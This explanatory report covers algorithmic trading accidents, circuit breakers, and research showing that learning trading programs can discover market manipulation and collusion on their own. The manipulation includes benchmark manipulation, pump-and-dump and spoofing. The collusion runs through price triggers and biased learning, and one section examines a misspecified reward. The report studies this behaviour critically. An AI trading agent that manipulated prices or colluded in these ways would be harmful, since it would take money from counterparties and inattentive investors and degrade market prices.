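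At the end of February 2018, another issuer, ProShares, reduced the promised multiple, m, of its inverse product from −1 to −0.5 and that of its double product from 2 to 1.5. For both, m(m − 1) fell from 2 to 0.75, which cut the forced buying by more than 60 percent.

### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges let customers make large bets with borrowed money, and a program closes a customer's position if the deposit behind it loses too much value. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Within a day, exchanges had closed more than $19 billion of positions, according to the data company CoinGlass.

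Suppose a customer borrows against 10,000 tokens that normally trade at a dollar each, and the exchange's program will sell the tokens if the price falls to 88 cents. That sale might push the price down to 84 cents, which triggers the sale of another customer's tokens. The program uses the latest price to value the tokens, but its own sales are producing that price.

The clearest example was on Binance, the largest exchange. USDe, a token designed to stay at one dollar, fell to about 65 cents there while trading close to a dollar on some other markets. Binance valued customers' deposits at its own order-book prices, so people who had borrowed against USDe lost their positions even though the token was selling for much more elsewhere. Two other tokens, which represent claims on other cryptocurrencies, had the same problem. Binance paid affected customers about $283 million.

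Binance maintains that this did not cause the wider crash. By its timeline, the whole market reached its low at about 21:20 UTC, and the three tokens broke away from their normal values only after 21:36. Binance has an obvious interest in this timeline, but if it is correct, the valuation rule worsened some customers' losses without starting the fall. The ordinary feedback loop, in which forced sales of bitcoin and other coins lower their prices and force more sales, could still have deepened the fall.

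Binance then began to take account of the tokens' redemption value, which should weaken the loop. But if a token's backing really fails, an exchange that relies on redemption value will keep lending against something nobody wants to buy.

This case is the least well documented, because the main figures come from exchanges and data companies rather than an official inquiry. The liquidation programs applied fixed thresholds. Some traders may have used programs that learned, but no public evidence shows that those programs played a part.

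### Knight Capital, where the loop was missing

Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes a failure quite different from the flash crash, although people often list the two together.

Knight had written new software for handling small investors' orders, but a technician copied it to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old, unused function, which the new orders activated. The function was supposed to break a customer's order into smaller ones and stop when it had filled the total. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares, so the function no longer stopped. It made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the other seven servers, which made those servers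 run the old function too.

Knight's trades moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. But Knight's program would have sent the same orders if prices had not changed, whereas the flash-crash seller and XIV's issuer traded more because of the effects of earlier trading. Knight's program lacked a useful kind of feedback, the count that should have stopped it.

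Better testing or a limit on the firm's total position would have caught Knight's error. A programmer who checked the XIV formula line by line would have found no error, because it worked as the sales documents described.

### Has a learning program caused such an accident?

As of early December 2026, no regulator, court or exchange is known to have established that a program trained by reinforcement learning, or a trader built on a language model, caused a market accident through feedback. Central banks have warned about what might happen if AI agents trade alike.

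The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that learning traders are safe. Aldrich and colleagues note that outside analysts can't see the specifications of the programs active during the flash crash. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every account but still had to classify traders by what they bought and sold. In those records, a program that learned to hold small positions could look identical to one that a person wrote to do so.

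### Circuit breakers

Regulators usually respond to these accidents with circuit breakers, rules that stop trading when a price moves too far. American exchanges adopted one for the whole stock market after the 1987 crash, but the fall on 6 May 2010 was too small to trigger it.

The five-second pause in the E-mini is the most famous success. CME Group credits it with giving buyers time to return, and the fall did stop at the pause. Aldrich and colleagues found another possible explanation. Reports of trades in the main S&P 500 fund had been arriving increasingly late since about the start of the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label those trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could tell again which prices were current. The researchers call this explanation preliminary and add that the pause may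 have been necessary for the data to recover. The effects of the two events are hard to separate because they happened so close together on a single afternoon.

In June 2010, the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for individual large stocks that moved 10 percent within five minutes. Since 2013, a broader rule called limit up-limit down has prevented trades outside a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. Trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band. Regulators also banned stub quotes and lowered the first threshold for a market-wide trading halt to a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500.

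The bands make one-cent trades in a company like Accenture very unlikely, but they can also interfere with the arbitrage that Menkveld and Yueshen think failed in 2010. On 24 August 2015, the bands triggered 1,278 trading halts in 471 stocks and funds. When some of the shares a fund holds aren't trading, nobody can be sure what the fund is worth, so traders hesitate to buy it even when it looks cheap.

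The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 triggered a halt, and after trading resumed the index finished the day down 12 percent. A pause can bring back buyers who were absent for mechanical reasons, but it doesn't help much when people have good reasons to sell.

A circuit breaker can also create feedback, because traders know what will trigger it. China introduced one in January 2016 that stopped trading for fifteen minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. It closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the session lasted less than half an hour. As prices neared a limit, traders who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell immediately. The regulator blamed this "magnet effect" when it suspended the rule after four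 trading days.

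## Will a learner find that it can profit by moving the price?

The programs in those accidents followed fixed rules, but a program trained by reinforcement learning can find its own strategy. If its trades move the price during training, it may learn to profit by moving the price. The evidence for this comes from theory and simulated markets.

### Losing on the trades and winning on the contracts

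Many financial contracts pay out on a benchmark, a published number computed from trades or quotes. Someone who holds enough of these contracts can gain by trading at bad prices if the trades move the benchmark. Human traders have long known this. American and British regulators fined six banks more than $5 billion for manipulating foreign exchange rates.

Suppose a benchmark is the average price of the 1,000 shares that trade in a day. A trader buys 100 of them for 10 cents more per share than they would otherwise have cost. This costs the trader an extra $10 and raises the average by one cent. If the trader also holds contracts that pay the benchmark price on 5,000 shares, the contracts gain $50.

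In general, buying m of N shares at an excess price d costs md and raises the benchmark by md/N. With contracts on ψ shares, the trader comes out ahead if

ψmd/N > md, or ψ > N.

The number of shares bought and the amount overpaid both cancel out. All that matters is whether the contracts cover more shares than the market trades, and contracts on a benchmark often far outnumber the trades behind it. (This ignores any effect on the prices other people pay, which would make the manipulation more profitable.)

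In *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019) simulated a market with ten ordinary traders and one manipulator. The asset's fundamental value fluctuates around 100,000. Each trader arrives at random, about fifty times in total, and each time gets a noisy estimate of that value and offers to buy or sell one unit. The benchmark is the average price of all the trades.

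The ordinary traders use a simple strategy called zero intelligence, in which each starts from its own valuation and asks for a random profit of up to 1,000. The manipulator does the same, then shifts its price by a fixed amount in the direction that helps its contracts, which cover 40 units. The researchers wrote this strategy by hand and offered five sizes of shift, from zero to 5,000.

They then searched for an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching to another strategy on the list. They ran each combination at least 50,000 times, in markets that differed in volatility and in the quality of information. In every market they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator shifted its prices by 2,500.

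The manipulator earned less from trading than it would have by trading honestly, but its profit on the contracts more than made up the difference. Ordinary traders gained too, because the manipulator offered them unusually good prices, so they had no reason to avoid it or complain. People outside the market who held the other side of the contracts lost money. The combined gains from trade also fell, because the manipulator's prices drew traders into positions they wouldn't otherwise have wanted.

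Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, added strategies produced by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions. They report the same pattern of gains and losses, in which the manipulator gives up profit in the market and earns more from its contracts, at the expense of the other parties to those contracts.

An agent like this can come to manipulate the price without being told to, because once its profit includes the contracts, trading at a loss can be its most profitable strategy. The experiment is less informative about how often a real agent would succeed, because the ordinary traders in it don't try to work out what the manipulator is doing. A trader who knew about the contracts could wait for the inflated bids and sell into them, which would make the manipulation more expensive.

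### A profitable round trip

A trader with no outside contracts can profit from moving the price only through the trades themselves. A trading plan is a dynamic arbitrage if it starts and ends with no shares and makes money on average purely through its own effect on the price. Whether such a plan exists depends on how a trade's effect on the price grows with the trade's size.

Suppose buying one share permanently raises the price by one cent, and every trade is priced halfway between the prices before and after it. A trader buys four shares one at a time and then sells all four together.

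| | Impact proportional to size | Impact grows with the square root of size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise caused by the four purchases | 4 cents | 4 cents |
| Fall caused by the sale | 4 cents | 2 cents |
| Total paid above the starting price | 8 cents | 8 cents |
| Total received above the starting price | 8 cents | 12 cents |
| Profit | 0 | 4 cents |

Price impact is concave when it grows more slowly than the size of the trade. Many small purchases then raise the price more than one large sale lowers it, so the trader can sell most of the shares near the peak price.

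Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether a program could learn to profit by moving the price. In their market, a trade of v units permanently moves the price by 0.0001 times v to the power of 0.1. This impact is extremely concave, so a trade a thousand times larger moves the price only about twice as far. Each trade also incurs a temporary cost of 0.0003v per unit, which keeps the best trades small.

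The program had 21 steps in which to trade. At each step it received its holdings, the time and the price, and could buy or sell up to 15 units, but it had to finish with no holdings. It trained for 500 episodes without being given information about how its trades affected the price. At first it mixed purchases and sales. By the end of training it bought at each of the first 20 steps and sold everything at the last.

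The researchers compared this program with a method that started with the correct impact formula but had to estimate the formula's three numbers from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each carried out at a steady pace. An optimizer then calculated the best round trip for those estimates. They also tested two strategies that used the true numbers, a numerical optimizer and a strategy that bought at one constant speed and sold at another.

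The table shows the average profit per round trip over 1,000 tests, in ten-thousandths of a unit of money, at three levels of volatility.

| Method | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True numbers, optimizer | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| True numbers, two speeds | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| Numbers estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Numbers estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
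| Reinforcement learning, 500 episodes | 11 | 5 | 5 |

At the highest volatility, neither the learner's profit nor the profits of the strategies that used the true numbers were distinguishable from luck. At the other two levels, the learner made a small but statistically significant profit. The estimation method beat the learner only at the lowest volatility, and only with ten times as much data.

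The estimation method lost so much because its optimizer used bad estimates as if they were correct. With 500 orders at the lowest volatility, for example, the average estimate of the temporary cost was a third of the true figure, which made large trades look much cheaper than they were. The learner's advantage therefore came partly from trading cautiously.

The comparison is also uneven. Tsaknaki and colleagues repeated the whole estimation procedure 100 times and averaged the results, because each result depended heavily on which orders the procedure happened to use. The learner's figures appear to come from one trained program, so they don't show how often training would produce a profitable strategy.

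### What was the program rewarded for?

The learner's reward at each step raises a more serious problem. Tsaknaki and colleagues give it as

r = Sv − κv²,

where S is the current price, v is the amount traded and κ is the temporary cost of 0.0003. Purchases are positive and sales are negative. The formula therefore credits the program with the price of everything it buys and charges it for everything it sells, the opposite of what happens to its cash.

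Over a complete round trip, this formula comes close to rewarding losses. A program that buys one unit at 100 and sells it twenty steps later at 101 makes a profit of 1, but its rewards are +100 and −101, which add up to −1 before the small cost term.

Training also discounts later rewards by 1 percent a step, so a reward twenty steps away counts for 82 percent as much. The purchase at 100 and the sale at 101 then score about +17. If the sale price is 90 instead, the program loses 10 in cash, but its score rises to about +26. A learner that maximized this formula would have a strong reason to buy early in almost any market, whether or not its purchases moved the price.

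Tsaknaki and colleagues recognize that the formula explains the direction of the trades. The purchase that maximizes the immediate reward is S/2κ, which is always positive. When they changed the sign of the formula's first term, the program learned to sell first and buy back at the end. The changed formula is close to the program's actual cash flow, but they report only the size and direction of its trades, not its profit.

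The change of direction doesn't by itself rule out manipulation. Impact is symmetric in this market, so selling slowly and buying everything back at once is as profitable as the reverse. Whether a round trip is profitable depends on the size of the trades. By the paper's profit formula, someone who buys the same amount at each of 20 steps and then sells it all makes money only if each purchase is smaller than about 0.14 units. The spread of the learner's results implies that it bought about 0.05 units at a time, well within that limit.

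The printed reward doesn't explain why the trades stayed small. At a price of 1, S/2κ is about 1,700 units, far above the limit of 15. Something else in the training may have kept them small, or the program may have used a different formula from the printed one.

The tests measured cash, so the learned strategy did profit from moving the price in that simulated market. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the program learned the strategy because it was profitable. To test this, researchers could train the program on its actual change in cash, then repeat the training in a market where impact is proportional to size. With the same two coefficients, every round trip there loses money on average. A program that had learned to exploit concave impact should stop trading in that market, while one following a quirk of its reward would keep buying.

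The difference matters less to regulators than to researchers, because a badly written reward can lead to manipulative trades even if no one was seeking a profit from them and the program was not optimizing for one.

### Manipulation as an option and as a discovery

Other experiments differ in how much of the manipulation the designer supplied. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) gave their agent honest actions, matching actions labelled manipulative, and the option of doing nothing. To buy manipulatively, the agent spoofed, which in their model means placing a large sell order, cancelling it and buying at the better price. The model assumes that spoofing works, so it can show when an agent would choose to spoof but not whether an agent would invent spoofing. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) builds in manipulation by rewarding some agents for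 trading frequently or in line with recent price movements.

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) gave the learner much less. His program could only buy one share, sell one share or do nothing at each of 800 moments in a simulated market. A genetic algorithm started with 10,000 random schedules of these actions. Over 1,500 generations, it kept the most profitable schedules and combined and altered them.

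The winning schedule bought heavily at the start, which pushed the price up. Many of the simulated investors followed trends, so they bought because the price was rising, and it kept climbing after the program had slowed its own purchases. The program then sold to them at the higher prices, a pump-and-dump that the algorithm found without having been given a description of one.

Mizuta also ran the algorithm on a fixed record of prices, as in an ordinary historical test, so its trades could not affect them. In this test, the algorithm simply bought shares below their fundamental value. The comparison shows that a learner can't discover the benefits of moving a price if its actions in training never move the price.

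He valued any shares the program still held at the end at their fundamental value instead of the market price. This meant the program couldn't gain by inflating the paper value of its own holdings, as the fund with a million shares could. To profit from raising the price, it had to sell shares to real buyers.

Those buyers were easy to exploit, though. The weight each investor put on past trends was a random number up to 100, while the weight on fundamental value went up to only 1. Every run also used the same random numbers, so the algorithm had 15 million attempts at a market that behaved identically each time unless the program changed something. Mizuta ran the full experiment once and argues that one success is enough to show discovery is possible. That's fair, but the algorithm found a timetable for one particular market, and it might fail in any other.

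### Spoofing without a spoofing button

In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023) work out the best strategy for a market maker rather than following a particular program through training. They reason that any learning algorithm that succeeds will end up using that strategy.

The market maker's objective rewards increases in wealth and subtracts a penalty of αq² for holding q units of stock. It can post a small order to buy or sell at the best price, post a large one, trade immediately or do nothing. None of these actions is labelled as spoofing, but the market maker can spoof by posting a large order on one side of the book and then a small order on the other.

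It works because traders react to the balance of orders. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, an order to sell Cisco shares at the best asking price had about a 10 percent chance of trading within five seconds when buy and sell orders were balanced. When buy orders outweighed sell orders, the chance was about 18 percent. A market maker who wants to sell can therefore post a large buy order first to make demand look stronger.

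Cartea and colleagues prove conditions under which this sequence is the best strategy for some values of α, and all six stocks they tested met those conditions. Spoofing is more attractive to a market maker who doesn't mind holding stock, because the large order might trade by accident. It's less attractive when the spread is small, because the market maker can trade immediately and cheaply.

The model's assumptions help the algorithm more than they might seem to. At most one unit of a large order can trade, and the model automatically cancels the rest before the next step. The algorithm can therefore tilt the order book with a large order while risking no more than a small purchase or sale, and it only has to discover how such an order can be useful.

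The model also assumes at first that a large order always shifts the order book in the intended direction. For several of the stocks, the result holds even if this works only half the time, but for Cisco and Intel it has to work at least 80 percent of the time and sometimes nearly always.

The Nasdaq data have the same weakness that Schmitt identified in records of past prices. They show how traders behaved when other people's orders, often placed for genuine reasons, had unbalanced the order book. If traders were partly responding to news that had also prompted those orders, a fake order would have less effect than the data suggest. A market maker could measure the difference by posting large orders at random times, but that experiment might itself be illegal.

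### Would it work in a real market?

A learner must detect its own effect on prices before it can exploit it. In simulations, learners seem well able to detect this effect. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, tested whether deep reinforcement learning traders can use public signals and adjust for their own price impact. The traders behaved broadly like an ideal trader who knew exactly how the market worked, though they didn't always match its results. Their task was to trade well despite their price impact, but the same skill would help a trader whose reward rises when it moves the price.

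The round trip in Tsaknaki and colleagues' market is the hardest of these strategies to use in real markets, because it depends on impact that is concave for each separate trade and never fades. The square-root rule applies to the total size of an investor's order, even if the investor splits it into pieces. If the four purchases in the earlier example count as one order for four shares, they raise the price by two cents instead of four, and the round trip loses about one cent. Real impact also fades, which would lower the price at which the trader could sell.

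The best expected profit from a two-speed strategy in their market also depends on the exponent. It falls from about 0.00104 to about 0.00006 if the exponent rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and nothing else changes.

Noise offers less protection than the results at the highest volatility suggest. Random price movements don't reduce the learned strategy's expected profit, but they make that profit harder to detect. At that volatility, it would take about 30,000 round trips to distinguish an average profit of 0.0005 from zero. That many trades is impractical for a cautious investor, but not for a program that trades all day or trains in a simulator.

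The highest volatility may also be too high. Tsaknaki and colleagues took it from the price movements of Microsoft shares over 0.39 of a trading day, the average length of a large order, but applied it at each of the 21 steps. If the whole round trip is meant to last 0.39 of a day, the volatility per step should be about 0.0037, close to the middle level, where the learner made a significant profit.

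There is better evidence that other forms of manipulation can be profitable. Sarao admitted manipulating E-mini prices, and investors do chase returns that a fund's own purchases created. So a learner trained in a realistic simulator that includes contracts on a benchmark, or trend followers to sell to, could plausibly find a manipulative strategy that also works in real markets. A program trained only on historical prices is much less likely to find one, unless it keeps learning once it starts trading.

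### Why intent is a poor test

American law often distinguishes manipulation from ordinary trading by the trader's intent. The Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures, defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade executes. To prove price manipulation under the same law, the government has traditionally had to show that the trader intended to create an artificial price.

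This makes sense for people, because the same purchases can be a hedge or a manipulation, as in the dispute over Credit Suisse's VIX futures. Prosecutors usually look for messages in which traders explain what they are doing.

A trained program may leave no such messages, and its builder may have intended only to make a profit. Mizuta cites the legal scholar Gregory Scopino, who argues that current American rules may then leave nobody responsible. Some fraud-based rules require only recklessness, which might cover a firm that saw the behaviour in its own tests and used the program anyway. But if a firm's liability depends on what it saw, it has little reason to look closely.

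The definition can be a poor fit for spoofing. Cartea and colleagues found that their market maker sometimes does better if its large order trades, because it can then quickly sell what it bought into the lopsided book the order created. For Amazon shares, in the situation they plot, spoofing is worthwhile only in this case. A human with the same preferences could truthfully deny wanting the order to go unfilled. The benchmark manipulator doesn't cancel any orders, and it makes real trades at prices it is willing to pay.

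Mizuta proposes requiring builders to prevent their programs from manipulating markets. A regulator would then not have to decide what a program intends, but would still have to decide which trades count as manipulation. European law already relies less on intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers trades and orders that are likely to send misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level, unless the trader can show that they had a legitimate reason and followed accepted market practice. Separate European rules require firms to test their algorithms for unintended behaviour before using them.

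Testing could also supply some of the evidence that messages provide in human cases. Investigators can run a program twice in the same simulated market, once with contracts on the benchmark and once without, which they can't do with a banker. If the program pays more than it needs to only when it holds the contracts, the contracts are the cause, whatever anyone intended. A change in its trading wouldn't be enough, since an honest hedger also trades differently when it has something to hedge. Stronger evidence would be the program passing up better prices that would have hedged it just as well.

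## Can learning traders act together without an agreement?

A fund with good news about an asset has to decide how much to buy before the price reflects the news. If a rival fund has the same news, both would earn more if both held back, but each could earn even more by buying more while the other held back. Human traders usually have to talk to coordinate on holding back, and investigators look for their messages. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated trading programs that could not communicate, and the programs still learned to hold back.

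### Two speculators with the same news

Their market extends Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In each period, traders deal in a new asset that pays its fundamental value at the end of the period and then expires, much like an option in its last hours. The value averages 1. Two speculators know each asset's value exactly, while noise traders buy and sell at random. A third group ignores information about the value, buying when the price is below 1 and selling when it is above. Dou and colleagues call them information-insensitive investors, and this report calls them inattentive investors. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders and sets a price, trying to keep its own holdings small and the price close to the asset's value.

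A speculator that buys x units at price p earns (v − p)x, where v is the asset's value. Because the asset pays out straight away, nobody can profit by inflating the paper value of a holding.

In the main version of the model there are many inattentive investors, and each unit bought raises the price by about 0.002. Suppose the value is 2 and the noise traders do nothing. The model then gives these results:

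| | Units each speculator buys | Price | Profit of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both compete | 167 | 1.67 | 55.6 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 |
| One holds back and the other cheats | 125 and 188 | 1.63 | 46.9 and 70.3 |

Dou and colleagues place the programs' profits on a scale between competition and full collusion:

Δ = (profit earned − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

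In the main low-noise experiment, Δ averaged about 0.75. Two speculators in this market can gain at most 12.5 percent by colluding, so the programs earned only about 10 percent more than they would have under competition.

### What the programs see and choose

The speculators use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated score for every combination of situation and order. A situation consists of the last period's price and value and the current value, and an order can be one of 15 sizes. The program has no information about its rival's orders or existence.

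After each period, the program updates one entry in the table:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation).

The forgetting rate α, usually 0.01, sets how much weight the latest experience gets. The discount factor of 0.95 makes the program count later profits almost as heavily as current ones. The program mostly tries orders at random at first, then increasingly picks the order with the highest estimated value.

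Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. Each run ended only when no program had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row, which took between 20 million and about 50 billion periods.

### A price that triggers punishment

Economists have known since the 1980s that firms can collude without seeing what their rivals do, provided they can see the price. In the table above, cheating raises the price from 1.50 to 1.63. The other speculator can't see the extra order, but it can see that the price was higher than collusion would produce for an asset worth 2. If both then compete for a while, the cheater loses what it would have earned from collusion. It gains 7.8 once from cheating and loses 6.9 in each period of competition, so two such periods are enough to make cheating unprofitable if the later news is about as big.

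Nobody programmed this strategy into the learners. Dou and colleagues explain how it develops in three stages:

1. While both programs trade at random, large orders earn more on average than small ones, so they get higher estimates.
2. As random trading fades, both programs place large orders. Prices respond strongly to news, profits fall to the competitive level and so do the estimates for large orders after a strong price response.
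3. Occasionally the last price has responded only moderately. A large order in that situation leads back to the strong price responses, where profits are low, so its estimate gradually falls below the estimate for a small order. Both programs then switch to small orders, which keep the price response moderate and earn more, so the estimates for small orders rise.

After a strong price response, a large order still has the highest estimate, so the programs trade gently after moderate prices and aggressively after extreme ones. This amounts to collusion with punishment, although the programs never detect that a rival has cheated. The third stage also depends partly on outdated estimates, because the programs rarely update their estimates for small orders until those estimates become the highest.

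To test for punishment, the researchers added an unexpected noise order that moved the price. When the order was about 0.25 percent of a speculator's usual order, the programs didn't react on average. When it was 2.5, 11.5 or 15 percent, they traded more aggressively in the next period and slightly more aggressively in the one after that. The next-period increase was similar for all three sizes, as expected if punishment starts at a threshold. The researchers also forced one program to overtrade for a single period. It profited at its rival's expense, and then both programs traded aggressively and earned less.

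In the most convincing test, removing the last price from the programs' inputs reduced Δ to zero, although nothing else about the market had changed.

### Losses that teach caution

Price triggers stop working when there is too much noise. The cheater in the example buys 63 more units than its share. The extra units stand out clearly in the price when the noise traders' orders typically come to 0.1 units, as in the low-noise experiment, but not when they typically come to 100 units, as in the high-noise experiment.

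The programs still earned more than competitive profits in the high-noise market, but for a much simpler reason. Noise moves the price a speculator pays for every unit, so profits vary more on larger orders. With typical noise of 100 units, a speculator's profit swings by about 33 if it buys 167 units and by about 25 if it buys 125.

Suppose a large order earns 10 on average and a small one earns 8, and a program with a forgetting rate of 0.1 has estimated both correctly. If it places a large order and loses 40, its estimate for large orders drops from 10 to 5. The small order now looks better, so the program stops placing large ones and the estimate stays too low. If it had gained 60 instead, the estimate would have risen to 15. The program would have kept placing large orders, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down to about 10. Bad luck therefore distorts an estimate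 for longer than good luck does, especially for large orders.

Random experiments could correct the mistake, but the programs run fewer of them as training goes on, and the results are also noisy. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, or collusion through "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger. Because both programs become too cautious, both earn more.

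When the researchers forced one program to overtrade in this market, its rival didn't respond, so there was no punishment, and the program went straight back to its usual orders. The forgetting rate also had the effect one would expect from a learning error. Δ was only 0.1 to 0.2 at the lowest rate tested, where each estimate averages over the most experience, and 0.8 to 0.9 at the highest.

### When each kind appears

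Dou and colleagues prove that even perfectly rational speculators can sustain price-trigger collusion only when noise is low and many investors are inattentive. When few investors are inattentive, the market maker sets the price mainly by inferring what the speculators know from the orders it receives. To keep their advantage, the speculators have to hide their orders among those of the noise traders, so the price is always too noisy to reveal whether one of them is cheating.

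| | Price trigger | Biased learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the programs learned it | Low noise and many inattentive investors | High noise, or few inattentive investors |
| Effect of more noise | Weaker collusion | Stronger collusion |
| Effect of more speculators | Weaker collusion | Weaker collusion |
| Effect of caring more about later profits | Stronger collusion | Almost none |

With many inattentive investors, Δ is therefore high when noise is either low or high, and lower in between. The switch between the two mechanisms happens when noise traders' typical orders are somewhere between about 3 and 20 units.

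Price-trigger collusion also survived when the two programs had different forgetting rates. Biased learning is more fragile, because a firm can profit from fixing its own program. The researchers tested this in the high-noise market, and the table gives the first program's Δ:

| First program's forgetting rate | Rival's rate 0.001 | Rival's rate 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

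The first program does better with the low rate, whichever rate its rival uses. If only the rival uses the high rate, the first program earns more than a member of a cartel would. But if both firms switch to the low rate, most of the extra profit disappears.

Dou and colleagues reply that programs may also collude on their forgetting rates. When the programs learned these rates themselves, both could settle on high ones. This seems less likely between real firms. An engineer who can raise profits by averaging over more data will probably do so, without waiting millions of periods to see how a competitor's engineers respond.

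### What it costs the market

Collusion makes prices less accurate because the speculators put less of their information into their orders. Dou and colleagues plot this effect, and the model's formulas give approximate sizes for it. For the low-noise market, a Δ of 0.75 corresponds to the middle column here, if both programs scale back their orders evenly:

| | Competition | Learned collusion | Full collusion |
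| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the news that reaches the price | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| Price informativeness (competition = 100) | 100 | 77 | 56 |
| Liquidity (competition = 100) | 100 | 70 | 50 |

In the first row, if the value is 2 instead of the usual 1, the price reaches 1.67 under competition and 1.58 under learned collusion.

In the other two rows, price informativeness is the variance of the speculators' orders divided by the variance of the noise traders' orders. In the low-noise market, that ratio is in the millions with or without collusion, so anyone who knew the speculators' strategy could still work out the asset's value almost exactly. Liquidity measures how little a noise trader's order adds to the market maker's holdings. Inattentive investors absorb nearly all of the orders in this market, so the market maker's share is tiny either way. An order moves the price by about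 0.002 per unit in all three columns, so an ordinary trader would hardly notice the 30 percent fall in liquidity.

The extra profit from collusion comes from the inattentive investors. In the low-noise market, each program earned about 54 per period and the inattentive investors lost about 108. In the high-noise market, the programs earned about the same, while the inattentive investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. But the noise traders would have lost about 20 under competition too, because their loss depends on the size of their own orders and how far each unit moves the price.

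### Programs that plan a bubble together

These programs made money by trading too little. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a follow-up study in which programs first trade too much. Goldstein, who worked on both studies, discusses the results in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum.

The new market includes trend followers, who buy after prices rise, and arbitrageurs, who have limited capacity to push the price back towards fundamental value. The programs also have a planning module that predicts how today's trades will change the market later. Goldstein calls the earlier programs "reactive" because they only respond to past outcomes.

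When good news arrives, the planning programs buy more than the news justifies. The price overshoots, which attracts the trend followers, and the programs then sell to them as the price falls back to fundamental value. The reverse can happen after bad news. Reactive programs in this market behaved differently.

Mizuta's program found a similar pump-and-dump by itself. Cooperation makes the scheme harder in one respect, because each program can gain by selling before the other. Suppose two programs have pushed an asset worth 100 up to 110. Whichever sells first gets close to 110, and its sales lower the price for the other. The bigger the bubble, the more a program can gain by abandoning the plan, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

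Punishment is also weak, because if one program refuses to join in the buying, there may be no bubble, and the others then have little to take away from that program. According to Dou, when trend following is strong, the programs get around both problems by converging on "compounded price-trigger rules", a more elaborate version of the triggers in the first study.

Goldstein thinks regulators may have more reason to worry about these bubbles than about the earlier collusion, because the bubbles make prices more volatile as well as less informative. That seems right if they would occur in real markets. But they depend on trend followers who keep buying into price rises that the programs create. Trend followers who repeatedly lost money this way might stop, and then the programs would have nobody to sell to.

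### Is this really collusion?

In the opinion column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He argues that collusion means a secret agreement, but the abstract of the first study rules out any agreement, communication or intent.

Economists have long used "tacit collusion" for firms that keep profits high without an agreement, by punishing rivals who compete. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that the researchers were looking for "implicit collusion that occurs between machines". Their definition requires that the traders earn more than they would under competition, and that each could gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by deviating.

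The price-trigger strategy fits the ordinary idea of tacit collusion well. A program that trades gently gives up an immediate gain because taking it would make the next period worse, whereas competing traders would take the gain.

Brown's objection is much stronger against biased learning. Two programs that have each learned to be too timid will meet both parts of the definition, even though neither one's behaviour depends on what the other does. A program with no rivals would presumably learn the same timidity and lose money by it. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that biased learning may not count as collusion by the standards of earlier research, but reply that it does about as much harm to the market. That harm is a good reason to study biased learning, but not to call it collusion.

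American antitrust law mainly targets agreements, so learned collusion of either kind may be legal. Goldstein thinks the rules may need to change. But a rule against the second kind would have to penalize firms for trading too cautiously, and that seems hard to enforce.

### Would real programs get this far?

The economist Hao Yang raised more practical doubts about the first study in his workshop slides, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. He asked whether anyone really trains a trading program for so long, and whether there is enough data to do it while market conditions keep changing. If a period lasted one second, 20 million periods would take more than three years of American trading hours, and 50 billion would take over 8,000 years.

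A firm can train its program much faster in a simulator than in a live market, but then it has to simulate its rivals too. Two programs that learned to collude in the same simulation have had millions of periods to adjust to each other. If two firms trained their programs separately, the programs would first interact in the market, and the experiments don't show whether they would collude there.

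Goldstein is less worried about whether the results carry over to real markets. He argues that people may behave differently in a laboratory, but AI agents don't know whether they are in one. This is true of a program that sees only two values and a price, but it doesn't address Yang's concern that the market will be different, whatever the program knows.

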